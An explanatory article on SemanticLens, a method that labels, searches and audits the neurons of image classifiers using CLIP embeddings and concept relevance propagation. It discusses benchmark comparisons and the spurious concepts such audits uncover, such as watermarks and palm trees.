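# SemanticLens: describing and auditing the components of neural networks

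## The problem and the tools the method is built from

SemanticLens is a method for describing and checking the individual parts of a trained neural network. For each part, it collects the images that make the part respond most strongly, turns them into vectors with a second, broadly trained model, and averages those vectors into one. Words and pictures can be placed in the same vector space, so a user can type "watermark" and find the parts that respond to watermarks. The user can also use the vectors to label the parts, compare two networks, or check whether a network's decisions depend on the features they should. Seven researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin developed the method. Their paper, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in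 *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 14 August 2025.

### Parts without a description

SemanticLens is motivated by a comparison with aeroplanes, whose parts each have a function that somebody chose. An Airbus A340-600 has more than four million parts, and Fraunhofer HHI (2025) points out that engineers must understand and document what each one does before anyone trusts the whole. Neural networks have no such documentation because nobody designs their parts. Developers choose the layout and the training data, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts all the numerical weights together until the outputs are right.

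The comparison with a wheel is limited because an engineer designs a wheel for one purpose, while nothing in training forces a part of a network to have a single purpose, or one that a person could put into words. Researchers have to examine each neuron to find out whether it does.

The missing description matters because a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face.

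*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported the best-known machine case. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, carried a small source tag in a corner. An older type of image classifier, not a neural network, had learned to detect the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's score for "horse" fell markedly, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy had not revealed the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection and included the tags.

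A neural network that the same researchers trained on these photographs did respond to the horse and its rider, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image border, which for aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they looked through explanations for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only when an automatic procedure grouped the explanations by similarity. So a person reading explanations one at a time can miss a fault even when the explanations show it. SemanticLens aims to remove the need for most of that reading.

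### Neurons, and why they can be hard to read

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function (often one that replaces negative values with zero) and outputs a single number, its activation. In convolutional networks, the standard type for images over the past decade, "neuron" here means a channel. A channel is a small filter that slides over the whole image and produces a grid of activations, which are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. One layer of an ordinary image classifier can have hundreds of channels.

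Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as stripes or dog ears. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Dreyer and colleagues show a neuron in a small image classifier from the VGG family that responds to both feathers and sunsets. An auditor cannot tell from a high activation of that neuron which of the two is in the picture, and a label that names only one of them is incomplete.

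A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an added network that learns to represent a layer's activations using a larger number of features, only a few of which are active for any given input. This is meant to give feathers and sunsets separate features. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) places this kind of sparse coding within a wider theory of how networks store many features in few units, and uses behavioural tasks to test whether the extracted features match human concepts. Dreyer and colleagues use plain neurons in all their experiments, but their method would also work with SAE features because it only requires components that have activations.

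### CLIP as a measure of meaning

SemanticLens uses a foundation model, usually a version of CLIP, as an outside standard of what images mean, so that it can describe what a neuron responds to without asking a person. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

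CLIP has two halves, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. In training, the model receives a batch of *N* images with their *N* captions. Training adjusts both halves so that the vectors of the *N* real pairs point in similar directions and those of the other *N*² − *N* possible pairs do not. Cosine similarity measures this and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After training, the vector for a photograph of a palm tree is close to the vector for the words "palm tree", so a user can search images with text that nobody attached to them. SemanticLens represents a neuron by an average of image vectors, called its semantic embedding, so a user can search neurons with text too.

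CLIP also has Clever Hans faults. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that the original CLIP placed two pictures of garbage trucks close together partly because both had a text logo in the lower left corner. They then trained a classifier on CLIP's vectors to tell eight kinds of truck apart. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% on ordinary pictures to 80.5% when they inserted a logo into every one. They attribute this to CLIP's training, which amplifies lettering and faces because these often help to match a picture with its caption. Wojciech Samek, who co-leads the SemanticLens work, co-wrote the paper. The finding matters for SemanticLens because, if lettering strongly affects how similar CLIP rates two images, a neuron whose example images merely happen to contain lettering could receive a misleading vector. Dreyer and colleagues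 mostly use newer models than the one tested in that paper, and these may or may not share the fault to the same degree.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A vector that describes a neuron does not show whether the network uses that neuron for a given decision. To find this out, the group used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from its own earlier work. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a way to divide the score that a network gives to its answer among the pixels of the input. LRP works backwards from the output. At every step, it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed.

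In symbols, let neuron *i* have activation $a_i$ and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of its connection to neuron *j* in the next layer. Its contribution to *j* is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the contributions to *j* add up to $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$. If *j* has relevance $R_j$, then *i* receives from it

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j ,$$

and the relevance of *i* is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. Nothing gets lost on the way down, so the relevances in each layer add up to the same total.

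For example, a toy network might have two pixels, p and q, two neurons, A and B, and one output. A receives 2 from p and 1 from q, so its activation is 3. B receives 1 from p and 4 from q, so its activation is 5. The connection from A to the output has weight 1 and the one from B has weight 0.2, so A contributes 3 to the output and B contributes 1. The output starts with a relevance of 1, so each share is a fraction of the total. This relevance is divided in proportion to the contributions, giving A 0.75 and B 0.25. A splits its 0.75 in the ratio 2 to 1, which sends 0.50 to p and 0.25 to q. B splits its 0.25 in the ratio 1 to 4, which sends 0.05 to p and 0.20 to q. Pixel p ends with 0.55 and pixel q with 0.45.

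Activation measures how strongly a neuron responds to an input. Relevance is the neuron's computed share in one prediction. Neuron B is more active than neuron A but has only a third of A's relevance, because B's connection to the output is weak.

Conserving total relevance does not determine the individual scores uniquely. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel could ever count as evidence against it. The proportional rule avoids this problem, but it breaks down when $z_j$ is zero, and practical versions modify it in different ways for different layers. In *Inspecting AI Like Engineers*, a keynote talk on SemanticLens, Samek (2025) still asks the audience which rule is right. A relevance score is therefore a share of the output assigned by a chosen rule. To learn what happens without a neuron,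 one has to switch it off and run the network again.

### Concept relevance propagation

LRP produces one heatmap per prediction, and the heatmap mixes everything together. If it lights up a bird's head, the reason could be the colour of a stripe, the shape of the eye, or both. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023, separate the strands. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs the same backward pass but lets relevance through only at neurons that the user has chosen:

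$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, \delta_j\, R_j(x \mid \theta) .$$

Here *x* is the input, $\theta$ is the set of conditions (which output to explain, which neurons to keep), and $\delta_j$ is 1 if neuron *j* is kept and 0 otherwise. In layers where the user sets no condition, all neurons are kept.

In the toy network, conditioning on A means that B's 0.25 stops at B. The pixels then receive only what comes through A.

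| Backward pass | Pixel p | Pixel q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, through both neurons | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| CRP, through A only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| CRP, through B only | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The two CRP rows add up to the LRP row. LRP alone suggests that the pixels matter about equally, while CRP shows that neuron A's part of the decision comes mainly from pixel p and neuron B's mainly from pixel q. Each CRP row's total is that neuron's relevance for the prediction.

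In a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted mostly the head. CRP located a "red spot" neuron and a "black eyes" neuron there, and two neurons for dotted texture on the torso. The dots were the most relevant feature for the prediction, which the ordinary heatmap did not reveal.

A heatmap doesn't show what a neuron responds to in general, so CRP also displays example images for each neuron. The established way to choose them is to rank a dataset's images by the neuron's activation, either summed over all positions in the image or taken at the strongest position, and keep the top few. Achtibat and colleagues add a second way, which ranks the images by the neuron's relevance for a chosen prediction. The two rankings can select quite different images. For one group of neurons in a VGG-16 network, the examples chosen by activation looked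 like white strokes of any kind, while those chosen by relevance showed white strokes in written characters. These characters turned out to be faint watermarks on pictures of safes, whistles, mops, can openers and several other classes. The network also used one of these neurons for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, where white strokes are valid evidence.

The researchers then set the 20 most relevant watermark neurons to zero, one after another, for a picture of a safe. The network's confidence changed, but it still classified the picture correctly without the watermark. High relevance for a spurious concept (a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but is not a valid reason for it) is therefore good grounds for suspicion, and switching off the neurons shows how much harm the concept does.

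### What CRP left to people

People can interpret CRP's output more accurately than plain heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 for each explanation method, whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. With CRP, participants recognised the influence in 89.1% of the cases where it was present and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. The next best method, Grad-CAM, reached 74.9% and 52.6%. Participants nevertheless rated the CRP explanations as the least clear, perhaps because there was more to take in. They also knew which artefact to look for, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar network does not.

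The larger gap was that CRP did not name the neurons. The researchers chose names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" by looking at the example images and relying on what they call their "subjective understanding". That works for the five neurons that matter most to one bird. But the skin-lesion classifier that Dreyer and colleagues later examine has 512 neurons in a single layer. Because CRP could not search for a ruler neuron directly, someone would have to look at all 512 to establish that none responds to rulers.

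SemanticLens hands the naming to the foundation model and keeps CRP for three jobs:

- Cropping the example images. A picture that activates a wheel neuron also contains road, sky and people. CRP computes a heatmap for that neuron alone, and SemanticLens crops the picture to the area where the heatmap exceeds 1% of its maximum. (Vision transformers, a newer type of network, need a substitute for this step.)
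- Scoring neurons for a prediction. An auditor can see how much each neuron contributed when the network answered "ox" or "melanoma".
- Linking neurons across layers. The relevance that flows from a neuron to each neuron in the layer below reveals what the higher one is made of. In the VGG-16 network, a neuron for "animal on branch" passed its relevance for one bird picture down to neurons for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

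SemanticLens goes back to choosing example images by activation. A neuron's vector therefore describes what the neuron responds to, whether or not any decision depends on it. The relevance scores are needed to measure that dependence.

The group's own descriptions differ on how much human work remains. The preprint describes SemanticLens as operating without human input, while the project page, Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens*, refers to "minimal human input". The second description is more accurate, because a person still writes the list of concepts to look for, decides which of them are valid, and inspects the neurons that match nothing on the list.

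### Earlier methods

Most of the techniques that SemanticLens combines already existed in separate tools. According to the survey in Dreyer and colleagues' preprint, Network Dissection labels neurons by comparing their activations with images that people have annotated in detail, and CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP in place of the annotators. Neither shows whether the network uses a neuron for its decisions. CRP and CRAFT do show this, but they don't provide labels. CRAFT first regroups a layer's activations into directions that are easier to interpret. TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to the difference between images with and without a concept. It tests only concepts that the user has thought of, so it can miss spurious ones that nobody suspected.

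The most similar method is WWW, a 2024 framework by Ahn, Kim and Kim that, according to the same survey, provides both labels and relevance scores. Unlike WWW, SemanticLens crops the example images and averages their vectors before comparing them with text. It also adds tools for auditing networks, comparing them and rating how readable a neuron is. ConceptEvo, from 2023, had already used such averaging to place the neurons of different networks in a common space. Fraunhofer HHI calls SemanticLens the first direct semantic representation of model components that is at once scalable, multimodal and free of human intervention. Given these precedents, the claim holds at most for the combination of these properties.

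## How a neuron becomes a vector that can be searched and labelled

To describe a neuron, SemanticLens needs the network, a large collection of images and a foundation model. The software runs every image through the network, records how strongly the neuron responds, and keeps the images with the highest activations, 30 by default. For a convolutional neuron, Dreyer and colleagues rank the images by the average over its grid of activations. They crop the chosen images with CRP, and the crops are the neuron's concept examples. The foundation model turns each crop into a vector, and the mean of these vectors is the neuron's semantic embedding:

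$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} \mathcal{F}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of concept examples for neuron *k*, and $\mathcal{F}(x)$ is the foundation model's vector for the crop *x*.

Even a tight crop contains things the neuron doesn't respond to, such as a patch of grass or somebody's hand. These vary from crop to crop and tend to cancel out in the average, while whatever the crops share remains. In experiments on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, 30 examples were enough to produce a stable vector. But if the same irrelevant thing appears in nearly every crop, it remains in the average too and can end up in the neuron's label.

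### Searching with words

A search starts from a probe, the vector of whatever the user is looking for. For a text search, the software puts the user's words into a few templates, such as "an image of a close up of …", and averages the resulting text vectors. It then gives each neuron a score:

$$a_k = s(\vartheta_{\text{probe}}, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k), \qquad s(x, y) = \frac{\langle x, y\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

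The function *s* is cosine similarity, and $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ is the vector of an empty prompt (the templates with no concept filled in). Subtracting the similarity to the empty prompt corrects for the fact that some neurons are fairly similar to any text about a photograph. The result is the neuron's alignment score, which is unrelated to whether an AI system shares human values. The search returns the neurons with the highest scores.

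Suppose, as a made-up example in two dimensions, that a neuron has three crops with vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.8, 0.467), which has length 0.926. Let the probe be (1, 0) and the empty prompt (0, 1). The neuron's similarity to the probe is 0.8 / 0.926 = 0.864, its similarity to the empty prompt is 0.467 / 0.926 = 0.504, and its alignment score is the difference, 0.36. Taken alone, the first crop would score 1 and the third −0.2, so a label based on any single crop could be badly wrong. The average is shorter than 1 because the crops point in different directions, but cosine similarity ignores length, so the score does not reflect how much the crops differ.

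Dreyer and colleagues searched ResNet50v2, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, using a compact version of CLIP called MobileCLIP. The query "watermark" returned neurons that respond to watermarks and other text printed over a picture. Earlier work had found such neurons largely by chance. "Person" returned one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. An auditor would want to know which classes depend on these two neurons, although a network may reasonably use separate neurons for people who look different. The search also found neurons for bioluminescence and for "Hamburg", the latter responding to harbours and ships. The related queries "animal snout", "dog snout" and "cat snout" returned different neurons.

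The search always returns a neuron, because one has to score highest even if the network never learned the concept. The user has to check the score and the concept examples before concluding that the network has a neuron for that concept.

### Labelling every neuron

Labelling reverses the search by matching each neuron to a concept from a list the user supplies. The neuron receives the concept with the highest alignment score, or no label if that score is below a threshold. For a given neuron, the empty-prompt term is the same for every concept, so it affects only whether the highest score reaches the threshold, not which concept has it.

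To label the neurons in ResNet50v2, Dreyer and colleagues used a list of several hundred everyday terms for colours, textures, animals, objects, scenes, plants and food, with a threshold of 0.025. Of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer, 146 received the label "dog". The next most common labels were "insect" with 34 neurons, "food" with 32 and "bird" with 31. ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, but the list had only the word "dog", so neurons for different breeds received the same label. Colour and texture labels were relatively more common in the early layers, and animal and object labels in the later ones.

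The labels can also point to gaps in what a network has learned. With a more specialised list of labels for the ImageNet class "ox", no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and the researchers suggest that more training data on them could help. But MobileCLIP may not place the names of these breeds close to their pictures, in which case a neuron for Herefords could exist and still go unlabelled. The number of unlabelled neurons also depends on the threshold, which was 0.01 in the ox analysis; a higher one would have left more neurons without a label.

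### Comparing two networks

Two networks with different architectures have no neurons in common, but their semantic embeddings lie in the same space. To compare network *M* with network *N*, SemanticLens finds the most similar neuron in *N* for every neuron in *M* and averages the similarities:

$$S_{M \to N} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}_M|} \sum_{\vartheta \in \mathcal{V}_M} \; \max_{\vartheta' \in \mathcal{V}_N} \; s(\vartheta, \vartheta')$$

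$\mathcal{V}_M$ and $\mathcal{V}_N$ are the sets of embeddings of the two networks. This average best match depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose *M* has two dog neurons, both at (1, 0), while *N* has a dog neuron at (1, 0) and a car neuron at (0, 1). Both neurons in *M* have a perfect match in *N*, so *N* fully covers *M* and $S_{M \to N} = 1$. Only the dog neuron in *N* has a match in *M*, so *M* covers half of *N* and $S_{N \to M} = 0.5$.

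This comparison needs no labels, and Dreyer and colleagues used DINOv2, a foundation model that handles only images. They found that ResNets of similar size resembled each other more than ResNets of very different size. The last layer of ResNet50 was closer to that of a VGG-16 than to that of the smaller ResNet34, even though the two ResNets belong to the same family. The formula may explain part of this, because adding neurons to *N* can raise $S_{M \to N}$ but never lower it, which gives a wide network an advantage as the target of a comparison.

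ResNet50 and ResNet50v2 are two versions of the same network, trained for 90 and 600 passes over the data respectively. ResNet50 uses a neuron for mop-like texture to recognise both mops and Komondors, dogs with white, corded coats, whereas ResNet50v2 has a neuron specific to the Komondor. ResNet50 also uses one neuron for a spotted texture to recognise both burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers. Dreyer and colleagues link the difference between the networks to other research in which long training made networks' internal features more class-specific. Consistent with this, ResNet50v2 has relatively more neurons labelled as whole animals and fewer labelled as animal parts, though two networks are a small sample.

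### Testing the labels

There is no answer key for what a neuron responds to. Dreyer and colleagues therefore adapted an existing test, CoSy, which rests on the idea that pictures of a neuron's label should activate the neuron. For every candidate label they generated 40 images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Let $m_k$ be a neuron's average activation on the images for label *k*, and let $m_{\text{low}}$ and $m_{\text{high}}$ be the lowest and highest of these averages among all the labels on the list. The score of label *k* for that neuron is then

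$$\frac{m_k - m_{\text{low}}}{m_{\text{high}} - m_{\text{low}}}$$

A score of 1 means that no other label's images activate the neuron more, and 0 means that none activate it less.

The researchers labelled the first 200 neurons in the last feature layer of five ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and three VGGs. They took the labels from three datasets. Paco has 531 terms, including many object parts such as "mug handle". Broden has 1,344 terms for objects, parts, colours and textures. ImageNet supplied its 1,000 class names.

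SemanticLens had two competitors, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) explains that CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to score how well each concept on a list fits each image in a collection. It then labels a neuron with the concept whose scores best match the neuron's activations on its top images. INVERT uses human-annotated images and picks the concept whose presence best separates the neuron's high activations from its low ones.

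| Network | Method | Paco | Broden | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2 | SemanticLens | 0.488 | 0.448 | 0.754 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.448 | 0.490 | 0.713 |
| | INVERT | 0.279 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| | Random labels | 0.129 | 0.086 | 0.055 |
| VGG-13 | SemanticLens | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.583 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.487 | 0.541 | 0.679 |
| | INVERT | 0.437 | 0.474 | 0.682 |
| | Random labels | 0.251 | 0.209 | 0.200 |

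All three methods do far better than chance. On ResNet50v2 each scores highest once, by about 0.04, with standard errors of around 0.02, so the top ranking is not very certain. SemanticLens does best on Paco, where it leads on four of the five networks. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to cropping, because a small part such as a mug handle is easy to miss in an uncropped photograph.

Averaged over all networks and datasets, SemanticLens scores 0.542 at its best setting. CLIP-Dissect scores higher at every setting, from 0.569 to 0.588. Dreyer and colleagues call their results comparable to those of the other methods, which is fair for the ResNets but too favorable for the VGGs.

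These figures are all for last layers. In the earliest block of ResNet50v2, random labels score 0.505 on Broden and SemanticLens scores only 0.534, probably because the lists contain few words for what such early neurons respond to. When no label fits well, all labels activate the neuron about equally, so the score means little.

### Why VGG networks are harder, and a weighted average

On the ResNets, labels improve with more concept examples up to about 20, then level off. On the VGGs, if images are ranked by the strongest point of the grid, labels are best with only five examples and get worse with more. Ranking by the average over the grid keeps their quality fairly steady. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that the examples for a VGG neuron have less in common, so each additional one adds more noise to the neuron's averaged vector.

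CLIP-Dissect suffers less from this because it weights some examples more than others, whereas SemanticLens weights all 30 equally. The paper therefore proposes a weighted average. If the three crops in the two-dimensional example had activations of 3, 2 and 1, weighting by activation would move the average to (0.867, 0.333) and raise the alignment score from 0.36 to 0.57. The score would rise because the crop with the highest activation is also the closest to the probe.

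*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) compared SemanticLens with other labelling methods on 200 units in each of four models, two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders attached to CLIP. Four of its five authors had also worked on SemanticLens. To score a label, they generated images from it and measured the unit's average activation on them as a share of its highest activation on real images. On ResNet50, SemanticLens reached 28.2%, compared with 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 31.0% for Linear Explanations, a method that uses the neuron's whole range of activations. Averaged over the four models, SemanticLens came last on this measure and on two others. It was also the most sensitive to extra examples. Going from 30 to 100 cut its ResNet50 result by 14%, compared with 5% for CLIP-Dissect.

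Their new method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), weights the examples by activation and also changes the vectors themselves. For every concept example $x^+$ it finds a contrast image $x^-$, the most similar image (according to CLIP) that activates the neuron less than average. It then subtracts what the two have in common:

$$v = \mathcal{F}(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \mathcal{F}(x^+), \mathcal{F}(x^-)\rangle\,\mathcal{F}(x^-)$$

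The vectors have length 1, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the subtraction. With $\gamma = 1$ and a contrast image at (0, 1), the subtraction removes the shared direction entirely, so the crop at (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 0).

CSP uses contrast images to deal with irrelevant content that averaging cannot remove. For example, one autoencoder unit responds to spider webs, but nearly all its top images also contain a spider, and older methods gave it labels such as "spider" or "garden spider". Using contrast images of spiders and insects without webs, CSP labelled it "spider web". For a ResNet50 neuron that SemanticLens had labelled "resort area", CSP gave "thatch palm", a tree that often grows at resorts. CSP reached 34.4% on ResNet50 overall.

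The subtraction can remove too much. An elephant unit, whose contrast images were other animals from the same habitat, was labelled "elephant tree", a plant. On skin-lesion images, the concept examples and contrast images were so alike, with an average similarity of 0.96, that full subtraction made the labels worse than those of plain SemanticLens. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 corrected the elephant label and brought the skin-lesion labels closer in quality to those of plain SemanticLens, but there is no principled way yet to choose the value in advance.

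It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the weighting. On ResNet50 the results rose steadily with $\gamma$, so the subtraction accounts for at least part of the improvement. Bouanani and colleagues also did not test any VGG networks, where Dreyer and colleagues expected weighting to help most.

### Labels that are not on the list

When labels come from a predefined list, a neuron can only receive a label on that list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by having a language model propose a concept, then generating images of it and measuring the neuron's response. The language model uses the result to propose another concept, and the process runs for ten rounds. One neuron first labelled "pool table" turned out to respond more strongly to weightlifting. On average, 25% of the concepts *LINE* found were missing from the predefined lists.

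On ResNet50, images of LINE's labels activated the neuron more strongly than a random image did in 97% of comparisons, against 87% for CLIP-Dissect and 88% for INVERT. The test somewhat favours LINE, which searches for labels whose generated images excite the neuron, because that is nearly what the test measures. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not include SemanticLens, but like CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, it is limited to labels from a fixed list.

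Bouanani and colleagues provide direct evidence of that. They showed a vision-language model each neuron's top images along with its contrast images, and added the model's descriptions to the list of labels. With these extra labels, unmodified SemanticLens improved from 28.2% to 34.1% on ResNet50, almost as much as CSP had gained with the original list. Improving the list may be the easier fix for someone who already uses SemanticLens.

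A neuron may respond to one thing at full strength and to another at half strength, but looking only at its top images leaves the second out of its concept examples. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to split the neuron's range of activations into five parts and explain each separately. In tests by Bouanani and colleagues, Linear Explanations produced the labels that best tracked activation over the whole range.

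### Dependence on the foundation model

SemanticLens relies on the foundation model for everything it reports about a neuron. If that model cannot distinguish two things, the neurons that detect them receive nearly the same vector, and a search cannot separate them. The model's biases, such as the original CLIP's bias towards lettering, also affect the labels. CSP has the same problem at two steps, because it also uses CLIP to choose the contrast images.

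The choice of foundation model affects the results, even among versions of CLIP. In the labelling test, SemanticLens averaged 0.542 with MobileCLIP, 0.518 with OpenAI's original CLIP and 0.491 with a version trained on LAION, an open collection of images and captions. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.576, 0.586 and 0.580 with the same three models. Without the template "a photograph of a …", SemanticLens's average with MobileCLIP fell to 0.497. SemanticLens reduces each neuron to one point in the foundation model's space, so it makes sense that it depends more than CLIP-Dissect on how that space is laid out.

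Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the foundation model and propose choosing one that suits the domain. For skin lesions, they used a version of CLIP trained on such images. Where no suitable model exists, they suggest using the network under study to embed its own concept examples, although its embedding space may be less well organised. A specialised model helps with unfamiliar material but is less effective against bias, because a model trained on the same kind of images as the audited network may have learned the same spurious concepts.

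Whoever runs the software makes this choice. The group has released SemanticLens as an open-source Python library, documented on the PyPI page *A package for mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI model*. The library has built-in support for OpenCLIP, a collection of CLIP models, and users can add others. The page's example code loads one of OpenAI's original CLIP models rather than the MobileCLIP version that did best in the labelling test, so a user who copies it unchanged may get poorer labels. The code averages the example vectors in a separate line, which would be easy to change to a weighted average.

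## How a model is audited

Search and labelling show what a network's neurons respond to, but a neuron that detects watermarks does little harm if no decision depends on it. An audit therefore combines the semantic embeddings with CRP's relevance scores to check whether the neurons that contributed to an answer should have done so. Dreyer and colleagues audited an ImageNet classifier this way, then a network that detects skin cancer.

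### The procedure

The auditor picks a class and writes two lists of short phrases. One contains valid concepts, such as "curved horns" for an ox, and the other contains spurious ones, such as "palm tree". Example images can replace the phrases. The software then scores every neuron *k* against both lists:

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{\vartheta_v \in \mathcal{V}_{\text{valid}}} \{ s(\vartheta_v, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k) \}, \qquad a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{\vartheta_s \in \mathcal{V}_{\text{spur}}} \{ s(\vartheta_s, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k) \}$$

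A neuron's valid and spurious scores are its highest alignment scores with any phrase on the corresponding list. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a neuron's closest matches are "curved horns" on the valid list, with a similarity of 0.22, and "palm tree" on the spurious list, with a similarity of 0.27. If its similarity to the empty prompt is 0.20, subtracting that gives a valid score of 0.02 and a spurious score of 0.07, so the neuron is more likely to represent palm trees than horns.

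The auditor also needs to know which neurons matter for the class. CRP computes each neuron's relevance for each test picture, and Dreyer and colleagues keep the neuron's highest value across the pictures of the class. This catches neurons that matter in only a few pictures, as a watermark neuron might. But one odd picture can also make a neuron look important, and ImageNet has only about 50 test pictures per class.

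Ideally, every relevant neuron has a positive valid score and a negative spurious score. A relevant neuron with a positive spurious score is a warning sign. Samek calls relevant neurons that match neither list "dark matter" and recommends inspecting their concept examples by hand. The auditor can then add any concepts this reveals to one of the lists. Finally, the auditor runs the network on pictures that contain only spurious concepts to see how much they change its output.

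### Oxen, carts and palm trees

For the class "ox" in ResNet50v2, Dreyer and colleagues drew an attribution graph, which shows how groups of neurons in one layer feed groups in the next. They labelled the relevant neurons in the network's last two blocks from a list of body parts, breeds, kinds of farm work and landscapes, and grouped neurons with the same label. They then used CRP to pass the relevance of the "ox" output down to the groups in the last block, and from each of those to the groups in the block below.

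The graph showed that wheels contributed to the answer "ox", presumably because many oxen in the training pictures are pulling carts. The researchers also used the graph to refine the label "long fur". The neuron with that label received much of its input from a group for grass, so they concluded that it responds to long-furred animals on green grass.

Some relevant neurons had no label because nothing on the list fitted them better than the empty prompt. The researchers looked at their concept examples and found three spurious concepts, which other classes also depend on:

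| What the neuron responds to | Other classes for which it is highly relevant |
|---|---|
| Indian people | butcher shop, scale, rickshaw |
| Palm trees | thatch, bell cote, swimming trunks |
| Watermarks | Lakeland Terrier, bulletproof vest, safe |

The preprint gives the number 179 to both the "long fur" neuron and the "Indian person" neuron. Either one number is wrong, or a single neuron responds to both concepts and neither description of it is complete.

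The researchers wrote 16 valid phrases, including "wide muzzle" and "short, rough fur", and 19 spurious ones, including "cart", "savanna", "palm tree", "indian person" and "copyright watermark". They kept only neurons in the last feature layer whose relevance reached at least 2.8% on at least one ox picture. These included neurons for horns and rough fur, but also neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. The researchers already knew about palm trees, Indian people and watermarks when they wrote the spurious list, because a person had found these faults by looking at neurons without labels, so the audit only confirmed them.

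To test whether the spurious concepts affect the output, SemanticLens used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of them without an ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores on these with its scores on real ox pictures. It summarised the comparison as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen ox picture gets a higher "ox" score than a randomly chosen picture without an ox. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If two ox pictures scored 9 and 7 and two cart pictures scored 8 and 3, the ox picture would score higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC would be 0.75.

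The AUC stayed above 0.98 when the pictures contained only an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart. It fell to 0.91 when they contained all three, meaning that about one pair in eleven was in the wrong order. For more than half of the pictures with all three, "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring classes out of 1,000, though not necessarily the highest, even though the pictures contained no animal. The network computes the "ox" score as a weighted sum over the neurons in this layer, so several modest spurious contributions can add up to an effect that an auditor could miss by testing one concept at a time.

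A generator that learned from internet pictures may have drawn an animal in front of some of the carts, which would lower the AUC even if the network had no flaw. Comparing the ResNet with a VGG-16 helps control for this, because both networks were given the same kinds of picture. The audit had found cart and savanna neurons in both networks, but palm tree neurons only in the ResNet. When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart in a savanna, the AUC fell below 0.9 for both. When palm trees replaced the savanna, the ResNet reacted much more strongly than the VGG-16. This is the best evidence in the ImageNet experiments that an audit can predict behaviour, although it covers only one concept and two networks.

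### Twenty-six more classes

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the alignment step on ResNet50v2 for 26 other classes, using a list of about 15 valid phrases for each class and no spurious list. Every class had at least one relevant neuron that matched no valid phrase. The network used snow to recognise shovels and children to recognise screwdrivers. For steel drums, it used the dark-skin neuron found in the search for "person", so it could be less accurate when players or bystanders have other skin colours.

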